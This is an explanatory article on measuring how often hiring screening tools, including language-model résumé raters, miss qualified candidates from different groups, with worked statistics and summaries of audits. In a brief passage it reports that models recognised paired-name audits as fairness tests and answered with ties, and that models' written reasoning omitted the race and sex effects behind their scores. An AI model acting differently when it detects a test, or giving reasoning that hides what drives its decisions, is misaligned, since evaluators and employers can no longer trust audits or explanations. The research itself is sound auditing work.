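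Further analysis of the same records will not show how many qualified candidates were rejected. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that biased diagnostic labels and real group differences look identical in observational data. It suggests comparing the labels with alternative outcomes or running a dedicated study. For an employer, that could mean having assessors mark work samples without knowing who produced them. Comparing interview results with manager ratings is less informative, since the same prejudice could affect both.

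### The missing outcomes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the other difficulty, which is that in many settings a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A judge must grant bail for the court to learn whether a defendant would return for trial, and an employer must interview or hire an applicant to learn whether that person can do the job.

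A tool might pass 200 people from one group, 80 of whom prove to be qualified, and reject 1,000. With no information about the people it rejected, the number of qualified people it missed could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the false-negative rate anything from 0% to 93%.

An employer that calculates the false-negative rate from its own records will get 0% for every group, because everyone with a recorded outcome passed the tool. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap measured on accepted people alone is always zero. They also analyse training a model on the accepted people to predict the outcomes of the rest. If 12% of the 1,000 rejected applicants were qualified but the model predicted 5%, the false-negative rate would be estimated at 38% instead of 60%. The distortion grows with the share of applicants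 rejected, so it's a particular danger in hiring. An employer that then adjusted its tool to close the measured gap might do so by exploiting the model's errors, without helping any qualified applicant.

### Passing a random sample of rejected applicants

The most reliable remedy is to let some rejected applicants through. The employer picks 100 of the 1,000 by lottery and interviews them alongside the people who passed. Suppose 12 prove to be qualified. Then:

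- Estimated number missed = 1,000 × 12/100 = 120
- Estimated false-negative rate = 120 / (80 + 120) = 60%

Without the scaling step, the estimate would be 12 missed candidates out of the 92 qualified people seen, or 13%. That is far too low, because the employer examined everyone it passed but only a tenth of those it rejected. Medical researchers call this verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical cancer scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of 100 patients with abnormal results and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of 400 patients with normal results and find five. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan misses 9% of cancers. Scaling up to all 500 patients raises the figure to 43%.

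The method assumes that the sample is random and that interview results don't depend on how applicants got the interview. If a manager chooses which rejected applicants to reconsider, the manager will choose the promising ones, and the estimate will be too high. If interviewers know that the tool rejected someone, they may mark that person down, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate will also be too low if the best of the 100 have found other jobs by the time the employer calls.

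In this example, the employer finds only 12 qualified people by interviewing 100 rejected applicants, but would find 40 by interviewing 100 applicants who passed the screen. Qualified here also means only that they did well at interview. To learn how rejected applicants perform on the job, the employer would have to hire some of them without regard to the interview, which is far more expensive.

Another lottery might have selected eight qualified people, or 17, instead of 12. A 95% interval for 12 out of 100 (Wilson's method) runs from 7.0% to 19.8%, or between 70 and 198 missed candidates. This puts the false-negative rate between 70/150 and 198/278, or roughly 47% to 71%.

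### Reweighting applicants who had an interview

An employer with old records can sometimes avoid the lottery. Before it had a tool, its recruiters interviewed some people whom the tool would now reject, and those people have outcomes. Inverse propensity weighting makes each of them stand for similar people whom the recruiters turned down:

1. From the application data, estimate the probability that recruiters would interview each applicant.
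2. Give each person they interviewed a weight of one divided by that probability. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background, each interviewee with that background counts as 20 people.
3. Run the new tool on the old applications.
4. Add up the weights of the qualified interviewees whom the tool rejects, and divide by the weights of all the qualified interviewees in the group.

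Reweighting works only if, among applicants with the same recorded details, those interviewed were no better than those rejected. Li and colleagues, who used reweighting to judge the applicants their algorithms would have chosen, argue that this is plausible at the company they studied. Recruiters there never met the applicants, and the software usually showed them a standard set of fields without a cover letter. However, recruiters could see which university an applicant had attended, while the data recorded only its rank and similar features. Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with theatre majors. Suppose 50 apply, recruiters interview five, and those five are better than the other 45 in some way the data doesn't show. Reweighting then treats all 50 as if they were as good as those five, and so overestimates the number of qualified candidates who were missed.

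The method also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. If a tool already rejects everyone below a threshold and nobody overrides it, there are no interviewees below the threshold to reweight. If the chance is tiny, the estimate becomes erratic, because one qualified interviewee who had a one in 500 chance of an interview adds 500 people to the count.

Lenders have long dealt with this problem, which they call reject inference, and their experience is discouraging. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those borrowers default. The bank had declined the people it thought most likely to default, and the paper concludes that the data do not identify the quantity that reject inference is supposed to supply. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that,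 when lenders repeatedly retrain their models, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (the true-positive rate) collapses, which an employer tracking only overall accuracy would mistake for an improvement.

### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

Some firms assign applications to human screeners at random, and some screeners are more lenient than others. At the company Li studied, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Because assignment was random, both saw similar applicants, so the additional people the lenient screener passed resemble some of those the strict one rejected.

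Suppose each screener handles 1,000 applications. The strict one passes 40 people, eight of them qualified, and the lenient one passes 60, 11 of them qualified. Three of the 20 extra people are qualified, so about 15% of borderline applicants are qualified. This assumes that the lenient screener would pass everyone the strict one passes, and that the choice of screener affects the outcome only through the interview. It gives no information about the 940 people both would have rejected.

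Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, try to cover everyone, using 595,186 New York City arraignments before 268 bail judges. Translated into hiring, the method needs two numbers for each group. One is the base rate, μ. The other is ρ, the share of the group's applicants who are both qualified and passed by the tool. The false-negative rate is then

1 − ρ/μ

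In the worked example, μ is 200 out of 1,200 and ρ is 80 out of 1,200, which again gives 60%. To estimate μ, the researcher plots each screener's pass rate against the share of the people they passed who were qualified. A line through the points, extended to a pass rate of 100%, predicts the qualified share for a screener who rejected nobody. A similar line gives ρ, with the tool applied to every application whether or not a screener passed it. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a 2024 working paper by the same three economists, notes that this method doesn't require lenient decision makers to agree with strict ones about whom to pass. But it does need enough variation in leniency.

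Employers rarely observe outcomes for enough applicants to extrapolate to the rest. New York judges released 73% of defendants on average, so estimating outcomes for all defendants requires a fairly short extrapolation. Li's company interviewed 5% of applicants, and an employer in that position would have to extrapolate from around 5% to 100%. Arnold and colleagues found that ignoring the missing outcomes changed their estimate of racial disparity by only 1.2 percentage points. That doesn't show that an employer could safely ignore them, because the judges could observe outcomes for most defendants.

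Comparing lenient and strict screeners is therefore more useful as a check on reweighting. If strict screeners' picks turn out better than lenient screeners' picks, after allowing for everything in the data, recruiters are noticing something the data leave out. Li and colleagues found no sign of this.

### Testing current employees

The carpenter figures come from the fourth method. It is quick, requires no interviews with rejected applicants, and uses actual job performance as the outcome.

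Estimating the false-negative rate from current employees assumes that good employees score like good applicants. The National Academies committee acknowledged that it had to extrapolate from workers to applicants. But current employees have already been through one selection process. Suppose 100 applicants would do good work, with 60 scoring above the new tool's threshold and 40 below it. The firm's old hiring process, which used similar criteria, hired half of the 60 and a tenth of the 40. Only four of the 34 good workers now on staff score below the threshold, a false-negative rate of 12%, compared with 40% among applicants.

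The distortion can differ between groups. If past managers hired minority applicants only when their qualifications were outstanding, minority employees will score unusually well, and their scores will understate how often the tool rejects qualified minority applicants. Experience can also raise employees' scores on anything the job teaches. If the vendor used these employees to build the model, as pymetrics did, the employer needs to test it on other people.

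### Small groups and comparisons between groups

The lottery method's precision depends mainly on how many rejected candidates the employer advances and how many of them prove qualified. Here is the worked example again with samples of different sizes, in each of which 12% prove qualified.

| Rejected applicants advanced | Found qualified | Estimated false-negative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
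| 25 | 3 | 60% | 34% to 79% |
| 50 | 6 | 60% | 41% to 75% |
| 100 | 12 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| 400 | 48 | 60% | 53% to 66% |

With 25 people, one more qualified person would raise the estimate to 67%, and one fewer would lower it to 50%. If none of the 25 were qualified, the estimate would be zero, but the interval would still reach 62%. An employer that advances a handful of rejected minority applicants and finds nobody suitable therefore has little evidence that its tool misses nobody. Published medical studies have overlooked the same uncertainty. Cronin and Vickers describe one that reported a sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test without a confidence interval, though a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

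These intervals treat the 80 qualified people who passed as a fixed number, which is right for estimating how many people the tool missed in this round of hiring. If the employer wants to predict how the tool will treat future applicants, the 80 is also subject to chance, and the intervals should be wider.

Suppose the tool also passes 800 majority applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, and rejects 2,000. The employer advances 100 of those rejected and finds that 10 are qualified. This gives an estimated 200 missed qualified candidates and a false-negative rate of 33%, with an interval of 22% to 47%. The two groups' rates differ by 27 percentage points.

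The 12 and the 10 are shares of the rejected applicants, not of the qualified ones, so comparing them would be a mistake. Checking whether the two intervals overlap can also miss real differences. A simple alternative combines the distances from each estimate to the end of its interval. The minority estimate is 13 points above its lower limit, and the majority estimate is 13 points below its upper limit. The square root of 13² + 13² is about 19 when calculated from unrounded figures, so the lower limit for the 27-point gap is 27 − 19, or 8 points. The same calculation with the opposite limits gives an upper limit of 43 points. Because this interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the employer had advanced only 25 minority applicants and found three qualified, the interval would run from −2 to 49 points, and the data would not rule out equal rates.

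Finding no significant gap for a small group is not evidence that the tool treats that group equally. The employer can get a larger sample by pooling several rounds of hiring, provided the tool, the threshold and the job have not changed much.

### When an assumption is in doubt

Sampling intervals account only for chance variation in who was sampled. If an estimate comes from reweighting or from current employees, the assumption behind it may cause more error than sampling does, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reduce that error.

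Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption with a range. The analyst supposes that rejected people differ from similar accepted people by at most some amount in how likely they are to be qualified, and calculates the highest and lowest error rates consistent with that. Increasing that amount until the gap between groups could be zero gives what they call a breakdown level. If reweighting had produced the figures above, 60% and 33%, and the majority's rate were held fixed, closing the gap would require that only 4% of rejected minority applicants were qualified, rather than 12%. People who know the recruiters can then discuss whether they could have been so perceptive that reweighting tripled the true number.

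Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, present a test for one pair of measures, classification error and equal pass rates. It may let an employer establish, with no assumption about the missing outcomes, whether some other rule would be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. The test doesn't estimate a false-negative rate, and the paper is a preliminary draft without an application to real data.

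An employer may also not need to know the rate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about randomised trials. If an employer randomly divides 2,400 minority applicants between recruiters working alone and recruiters using a tool, both halves should contain about the same number of qualified people. If the recruiters working alone pass 100 qualified people and those using the tool pass 80, the tool led recruiters to miss about 20 more, even though nobody knows the total. This works because people make the decisions in both halves and the employer sees what happens to everyone they pass. The employer can only calculate a range for how the tool would do without recruiters, because the tool would pass some people whom the recruiters rejected.

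### Missing race data and overlapping groups

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, lists the usual reasons this information is missing: the institution never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. Leaving those applicants out skews the estimate unless the tool rejects qualified applicants among them at the same rate as in the rest of their group. Minority applicants who expect discrimination may be the ones who leave the question blank, and they may differ from those who answer it.

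Some auditors infer race instead. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. The main analysis uses these probabilities as weights, following a recommendation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The paper also repeats the analysis with each person assigned to their most likely group. This is a good check, but both versions rely on the same estimated probabilities, so they can agree and still be wrong.

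Wrong guesses about applicants' race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true false-negative rates are 60% and 33%, but 30% of the qualified people labelled as minority belong to the majority, and 5% of those labelled as majority belong to the minority. If these errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the measured rates will be 52% and 35%, and a gap of 27 points becomes 17. But the errors may be related to the decisions. If a résumé tool more often rejects qualified Black applicants with distinctive surnames or addresses, whom BISG is also most likely to identify, the audit will overstate the rate for Black applicants as a whole. Asking applicants their race directly, and keeping the answers from the people and software that make decisions, avoids both problems for everyone who replies.

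Dividing applicants by both race and sex can reveal a problem that dividing them by either one would miss, but it makes the samples smaller. If the 100 rejected minority applicants in the lottery were half women and half men, and the 12 qualified people were eight women and four men, the estimated share of qualified applicants rejected would be 67% for women and 50% for men (assuming the tool had passed 40 qualified people of each sex). This 17-point difference would come from finding just four more qualified women than men in the lottery.

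Searching many such groups for the worst one adds to the problem, because some group will look bad by chance. Tomar ran repeated audits on American census survey data, leaving out groups with fewer than 25 people. When he compared runs with complete race data that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the people sampled, the race-and-sex group with the lowest accuracy differed 58% of the time. An auditor who reports the worst-off group should repeat the analysis to see whether the same group comes out worst, and preferably confirm the result on new applicants.

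Some groups are too small for reliable estimates, or missing altogether. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the hiring system at Barcelona's public employment agency, whose records included 285 non-binary candidates. They reached the shortlist at less than a third of the rate for men, though Galdón-Clavell cautions that the sample is small. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none were in the pipeline. Their false-negative rate is undefined because the system had no applicants of that age to reject, and an audit of the screening stage alone would have found nothing wrong.

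## What pass rates and résumé tests show about missed candidates

Auditors rarely know which applicants were qualified, so most report pass rates. Others test language models with copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name. People cite both kinds of audit as evidence about whether a tool misses qualified minority candidates, but neither measures how many it misses.

### Equal pass rates can hide unequal misses

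Everyone who passes a screen is either a qualified applicant whom the tool judged correctly or an unqualified one whom it let through. As a share of the whole group, the qualified people who pass are the base rate multiplied by the fraction of qualified people who pass, which is one minus the false-negative rate. The unqualified people who pass are the rest of the group multiplied by the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives

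pass rate = base rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The pass rate alone doesn't show how many qualified candidates a tool rejected, because it depends on three unknowns: the share of applicants who are qualified, the share of qualified applicants who pass, and the share of unqualified applicants who pass. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
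|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants passed | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified and passed | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified and passed | 0 | 20 |
| Missed candidates | 10 | 30 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 60% |

The equation gives a pass rate of 40% for both group A (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0) and group B (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4), so a pass-rate audit would find no difference between them. Yet the tool misses 60% of qualified people in group B, three times the 20% it misses in group A, and does no better than random selection in group B.

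Pass rates can also differ when qualified people in both groups have the same chance of passing. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and the tool rejects 20% of qualified applicants and passes 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, it will pass 45% of the first group and 31% of the second.

### The four-fifths rule

Auditors usually summarise pass rates as an impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group that passes most often. It is 1.0 for the two groups in the table, and 31/45, or 0.69, in the other example. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, hence the name "four-fifths rule". (What follows from it in law is a separate matter.)

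A handful of decisions can push a ratio below 0.8, so auditors also check whether chance could explain the gap. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the pass rate of both groups combined. The test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the tool treated the groups alike, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a tool passes 120 of 200 White applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 44%, the ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.04, so the tool fails both parts of the test. If it instead passed 11 of 25 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would drop to 1.53 and the result would no longer count as adverse impact.

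A lenient tool also satisfies the rule more easily. A tool that passes 96% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.83, even though it rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first. If all the applicants were qualified, its false-negative rates are 4% and 20%.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues conducted the largest study of this kind, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on online games. The records covered 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all their applications and found no group with a ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined theirs. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule job by job.

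| | Pass rate, all applications | Ratio to White pass rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) |

Combining pass rates across positions can hide gaps that cancel each other out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still have matching overall pass rates for men and women. Audits under New York City's hiring law may pool data across employers in this way. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

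The 10.62% is a share of the positions with enough data to test, meaning at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The figure is cautious because the study corrected for the gaps that appear by chance when testing hundreds of positions, limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged. Without the correction, 136 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, rather than 82. The 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model it builds.

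If the flagged positions had recommended Black applicants as often as they recommended the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied. Both figures are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record.

The 11,513 figure is a shortfall in recommendations, not a count of missed candidates, because the study did not measure whether rejected applicants were qualified. By the study's figures, the models rejected roughly 73,000 applications from Black applicants, and the number from qualified people could be well below or well above 11,513.

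### Rejected everywhere

Being missed by one employer matters less if the next one judges the applicant independently. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by measuring how often people who applied to several pymetrics positions were recommended for none of them, which they call systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The study's own baseline is more careful because it uses the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to. Systemic rejection was above that baseline for every number of applications they compared.

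The study's headline figure, a 4% rate at ten applications, represents only about 20 of the 522 people who made exactly ten. The overall pattern is based on far more data, from over 500,000 people who applied more than once.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies screened in different ways, and the share of fictitious applicants rejected by all of them was about what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This supports the idea that employers' decisions become linked when they use the same vendor, although the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the researchers had to decide which fictitious résumés counted as the same person.

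The excess could also arise because people who get a job stop applying, so those who reach ten applications will include a disproportionate number whom employers keep rejecting. To avoid this problem, the same study included a simulation in which Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. The researchers then limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, about 145 per person. An applicant would need to try 25 of these to bring the risk of rejection by all 25 below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

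The simulation doesn't account for differences in ability. Accurate models would also repeatedly reject the same weak applicants, so an employer would hope to see somewhat more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce. A high rate of systemic rejection is therefore weak evidence of how many qualified people the models miss.

### A public employment agency

Galdón-Clavell found gaps hidden in the same way at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. There was no such gap in part-time or low-paid work.

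Staff at this agency search a vendor's database and draw up the shortlist by hand, so the software may not be responsible for the gap. Nobody records whom the search left out. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because staff choose which vacancies to match people with. That seems fair, but the data don't cover skills or work experience, so differences in qualifications could still explain the gap.

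The agency shortlisted people with degrees and other higher qualifications 40% to 42% less often than high-school graduates. It may have been turning away capable people as overqualified, or many of the vacancies may have suited someone else better. The pass rates would be the same in either case, although the first would mean many missed candidates and the second might mean none.

### Holding qualifications fixed

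Changing only the name on an application removes this uncertainty. Economists have long tested employers this way, and researchers now do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some employers use these models to read résumés.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used both pass rates and résumé tests on the same set of applications. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the applications of 801 people who had sought teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and had it rate each person from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. The estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have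 shown whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) made eight versions of every application, with names and pronouns suggesting different races and sexes, and had eight large language models rate them. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above White ones. The paper suggests that the cause may be the later stages of training, when developers try to correct a model's biases.

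### Which names do the models favour?

In 2024, University of Washington researchers reported that three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Many later studies have found the opposite.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models decide whether to call back fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its callback rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White names, slightly more than the 1.6-point difference in the experiment on large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine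 significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. This may be right, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation, and other audits of GPT-3.5 found different results. The Texas study found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men, with Black women highest and Black men lowest. The three audits may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different jobs, instructions and applications, which seem to matter at least as much as the model's age.

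*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed this by varying the instructions. Models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias in a simple test. When the researchers added the company's name, location and a culture description from Meta's careers page, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, the differences reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer reading it would not have seen the bias.

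Two audits from late 2026 found disadvantages for women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that assertive language in job advertisements lowered six models' scores for female candidates, and that wording that hinted at exclusion lowered scores for candidates who were not White. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions estimates 1% to 3% higher. The versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, with words like "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. Where the study could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns alone, that effect accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The salary estimates also don't show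 whether the models would reject more women.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) casts the most doubt on racial gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between racial groups in any of 36 tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was about 0.2 percentage points, and its interval included zero. They used only 12 base résumés for hiring, which limits how far the result generalises.

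Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the method. When they had the models rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the result was a tie every time. The same happened when the applications differed only in a hobby. When they then asked what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. A tie in such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would treat ordinary applicants, so they hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. They still found no racial preference, but the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. This effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though the data could not show that it was reliably larger.

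The model, the job advertisement, the instructions and the form of the question can all change the direction of bias, so an employer would have to test the combination it uses rather than rely on a general answer.

Small differences in score can affect who passes. In the experiment that VoxDev describes, GPT-3.5 marked Black men down by 0.3 points out of 100. With a threshold of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, that reduced Black men's chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points.

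### Even-handed because it cannot judge

A tool that hardly distinguishes between applicants will do well in both kinds of audit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms, some in both a fast and a slow version, by changing the names on three fictitious résumés. The biases had no consistent direction. The fast version of xAI's Grok looked the fairest on two of the résumés, where its average score was the same for every group and for the résumé with no name.

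Webster then submitted each résumé for the wrong jobs as well as the right one. For a human resources (HR) job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave an HR manager's résumé 83, a bank call-centre manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all the jobs, the match between résumé and role explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none in Grok's.

If an employer passed everyone with a score above 80, a tool like this would miss no qualified candidates, but only because it would screen nobody out. If the employer could interview only 40 people from each group of 100, it would in effect have to choose them at random. With 50 qualified people in each group, it would miss about 30 of them in each, a false-negative rate of 60%. The impact ratio would still be 1.0, and changing the name on a résumé would make no difference.

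### From an audit result to a number of missed candidates

Pass rates do set a minimum on the false-negative rate if the employer has even a rough idea of the base rate. A tool cannot pass more qualified people than it passes people, so

false-negative rate ≥ 1 − (pass rate / base rate)

If 20% of a group is qualified and a tool passes 5% of the group, it must miss at least 75% of the qualified people, however accurate it is. When a tool passes more people than are qualified, these percentages alone can't show whether it missed any qualified people. Pymetrics models passed 52.5% of applications from Black applicants. If qualified people submitted 30% of the applications from this group, the false-negative rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about rejected applicants, such as interviews with a random sample of them.

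Paired tests need a different adjustment. Both versions of a résumé describe the same person, so the base rate is the same for both names, and the gap in pass rates is

base rate × gap among qualified + (1 − base rate) × gap among unqualified

Suppose half the test résumés describe qualified people. If a tool passes the version with a minority name 4 percentage points less often when the person is qualified, and 4 points more often when the person isn't, the overall pass rates will show no gap. An auditor can find the hidden gaps by having people who know the job label the résumés first, then reporting results for the qualified ones separately. The gap in pass rates among qualified résumés is the difference in false-negative rates caused by the name alone, at least for résumés like those tested.

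Webster comes close to this, because three experienced recruiters had ranked the résumés by how well they suited the job. The fast version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower when the résumé carried a name, whatever race or sex the name suggested. For the highly qualified candidate, adding a name changed the score by less than 2 points. The largest penalties therefore went to a candidate an employer would probably have been right to reject. For the candidate ranked between these two, the score fell 15 points with a White man's name and 3 to 6 points with names from the other groups, so any additional missed candidates at that level would mostly have been White men.

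Testing the same résumé under different names can't detect a bias that works through the rest of the application. Suppose a tool removes names and rejects any résumé that lacks a certain phrase, which 20% of qualified majority applicants and 40% of qualified minority applicants don't use. Changing the name has no effect, but the false-negative rate is twice as high for minority applicants. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) suggests that this is a practical concern, since it found less bias by sex and race in recent models but still a significant bias by educational background. The name test can't be used on pymetrics, because it scores game play and there is no name to change.

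The two methods can give opposite results for the same model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports an impact ratio for Black candidates of 0.86 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.99 with Match Score, the purpose-built hiring model that it recommends. It attributes the language models' lower ratios to inherent bias. But GPT-4o was one of the models that favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks gave it identical résumés with Meta's company description. Both findings could be correct. GPT-4o might slightly favour Black names but mark down schools, employers or phrases that appear more often on Black applicants' résumés, and so could be missing many qualified Black candidates. Or a smaller share of the Black candidates in the 2025 paper's sample might have suited the jobs, and GPT-4o might miss qualified Black candidates no more often than other qualified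 candidates.

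## Finding the cause of an unequal false-negative rate

An employer that finds a gap in its estimated false-negative rates still doesn't know the cause. The accuracy argument is strongest when the cause is outside the employer's control. At least five causes can produce the same gap, and one of them operates even when equal scores mean the same thing in every group.

### A calibrated score that misses one group more often

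Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. It gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.3 and passes anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The score is calibrated, so in both groups 80% of the people who score 0.8 are qualified, and so are 30% of those who score 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, passed | 60 (48 qualified) | 30 (24 qualified) |
| Score 0.3, rejected | 40 (12 qualified) | 70 (21 qualified) |
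| False-negative rate | 12 of 60, 20% | 21 of 45, 47% |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 40, 30% | 6 of 55, 11% |

The tool misses qualified people in group B more than twice as often as in group A, although a score of 0.3 means the same chance of being qualified in both groups. The gap arises because the groups' scores are distributed differently and the score predicts imperfectly. Group B has more low scorers, so a larger share of its qualified people score low.

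Statisticians call this infra-marginality. The employer uses the same cutoff score, or margin, for both groups, but each group's error rates also depend on how its scores are distributed far from that cutoff. The gap can therefore arise without any difference in standards, as the National Academies committee said of the GATB.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the gap is unavoidable. A score of 0.3 is an average over people the tool can't distinguish. Suppose a short work sample would divide group B's 70 low scorers into 20 people with an 80% chance of being qualified and 50 with a 10% chance. That gives 16 plus five qualified people, the same 21 as before, so the original score was perfectly calibrated. But an employer that used the work sample and also passed those 20 would miss only five of group B's 45 qualified people, or 11%. If the work sample added no information about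 group A, A would then have the higher false-negative rate. A gap is unavoidable only to the extent that it would remain with the best information anyone could reasonably collect.

An employer can check whether score distributions account for its gap by calculating the false-negative rate that the scores imply:

implied false-negative rate = sum of rejected applicants' scores / sum of all applicants' scores

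For group B, this is 21/45, or 47%. If the rate estimated from real outcomes, such as interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants, is close to the calculated rate in each group, the score distributions explain the gap. If it isn't, the scores are wrong at some levels, and comparing them with outcomes at each level will show which.

| Cause | What the employer would see | Test | Source of the gap |
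|---|---|---|---|
| Different score distributions, imperfect prediction | Equal scores mean the same in both groups, and better data don't help | Compare implied and estimated rates | The world |
| Too few training examples | The group's errors fall as its examples increase | Retrain on samples of different sizes | The data collected |
| Features that predict less well for the group | The group's errors level off at a higher rate | Add features | The data collected |
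| Biased outcome labels | Scores match the labels but not independent evidence of good work | Compare labels with blind-marked work | The data collected |
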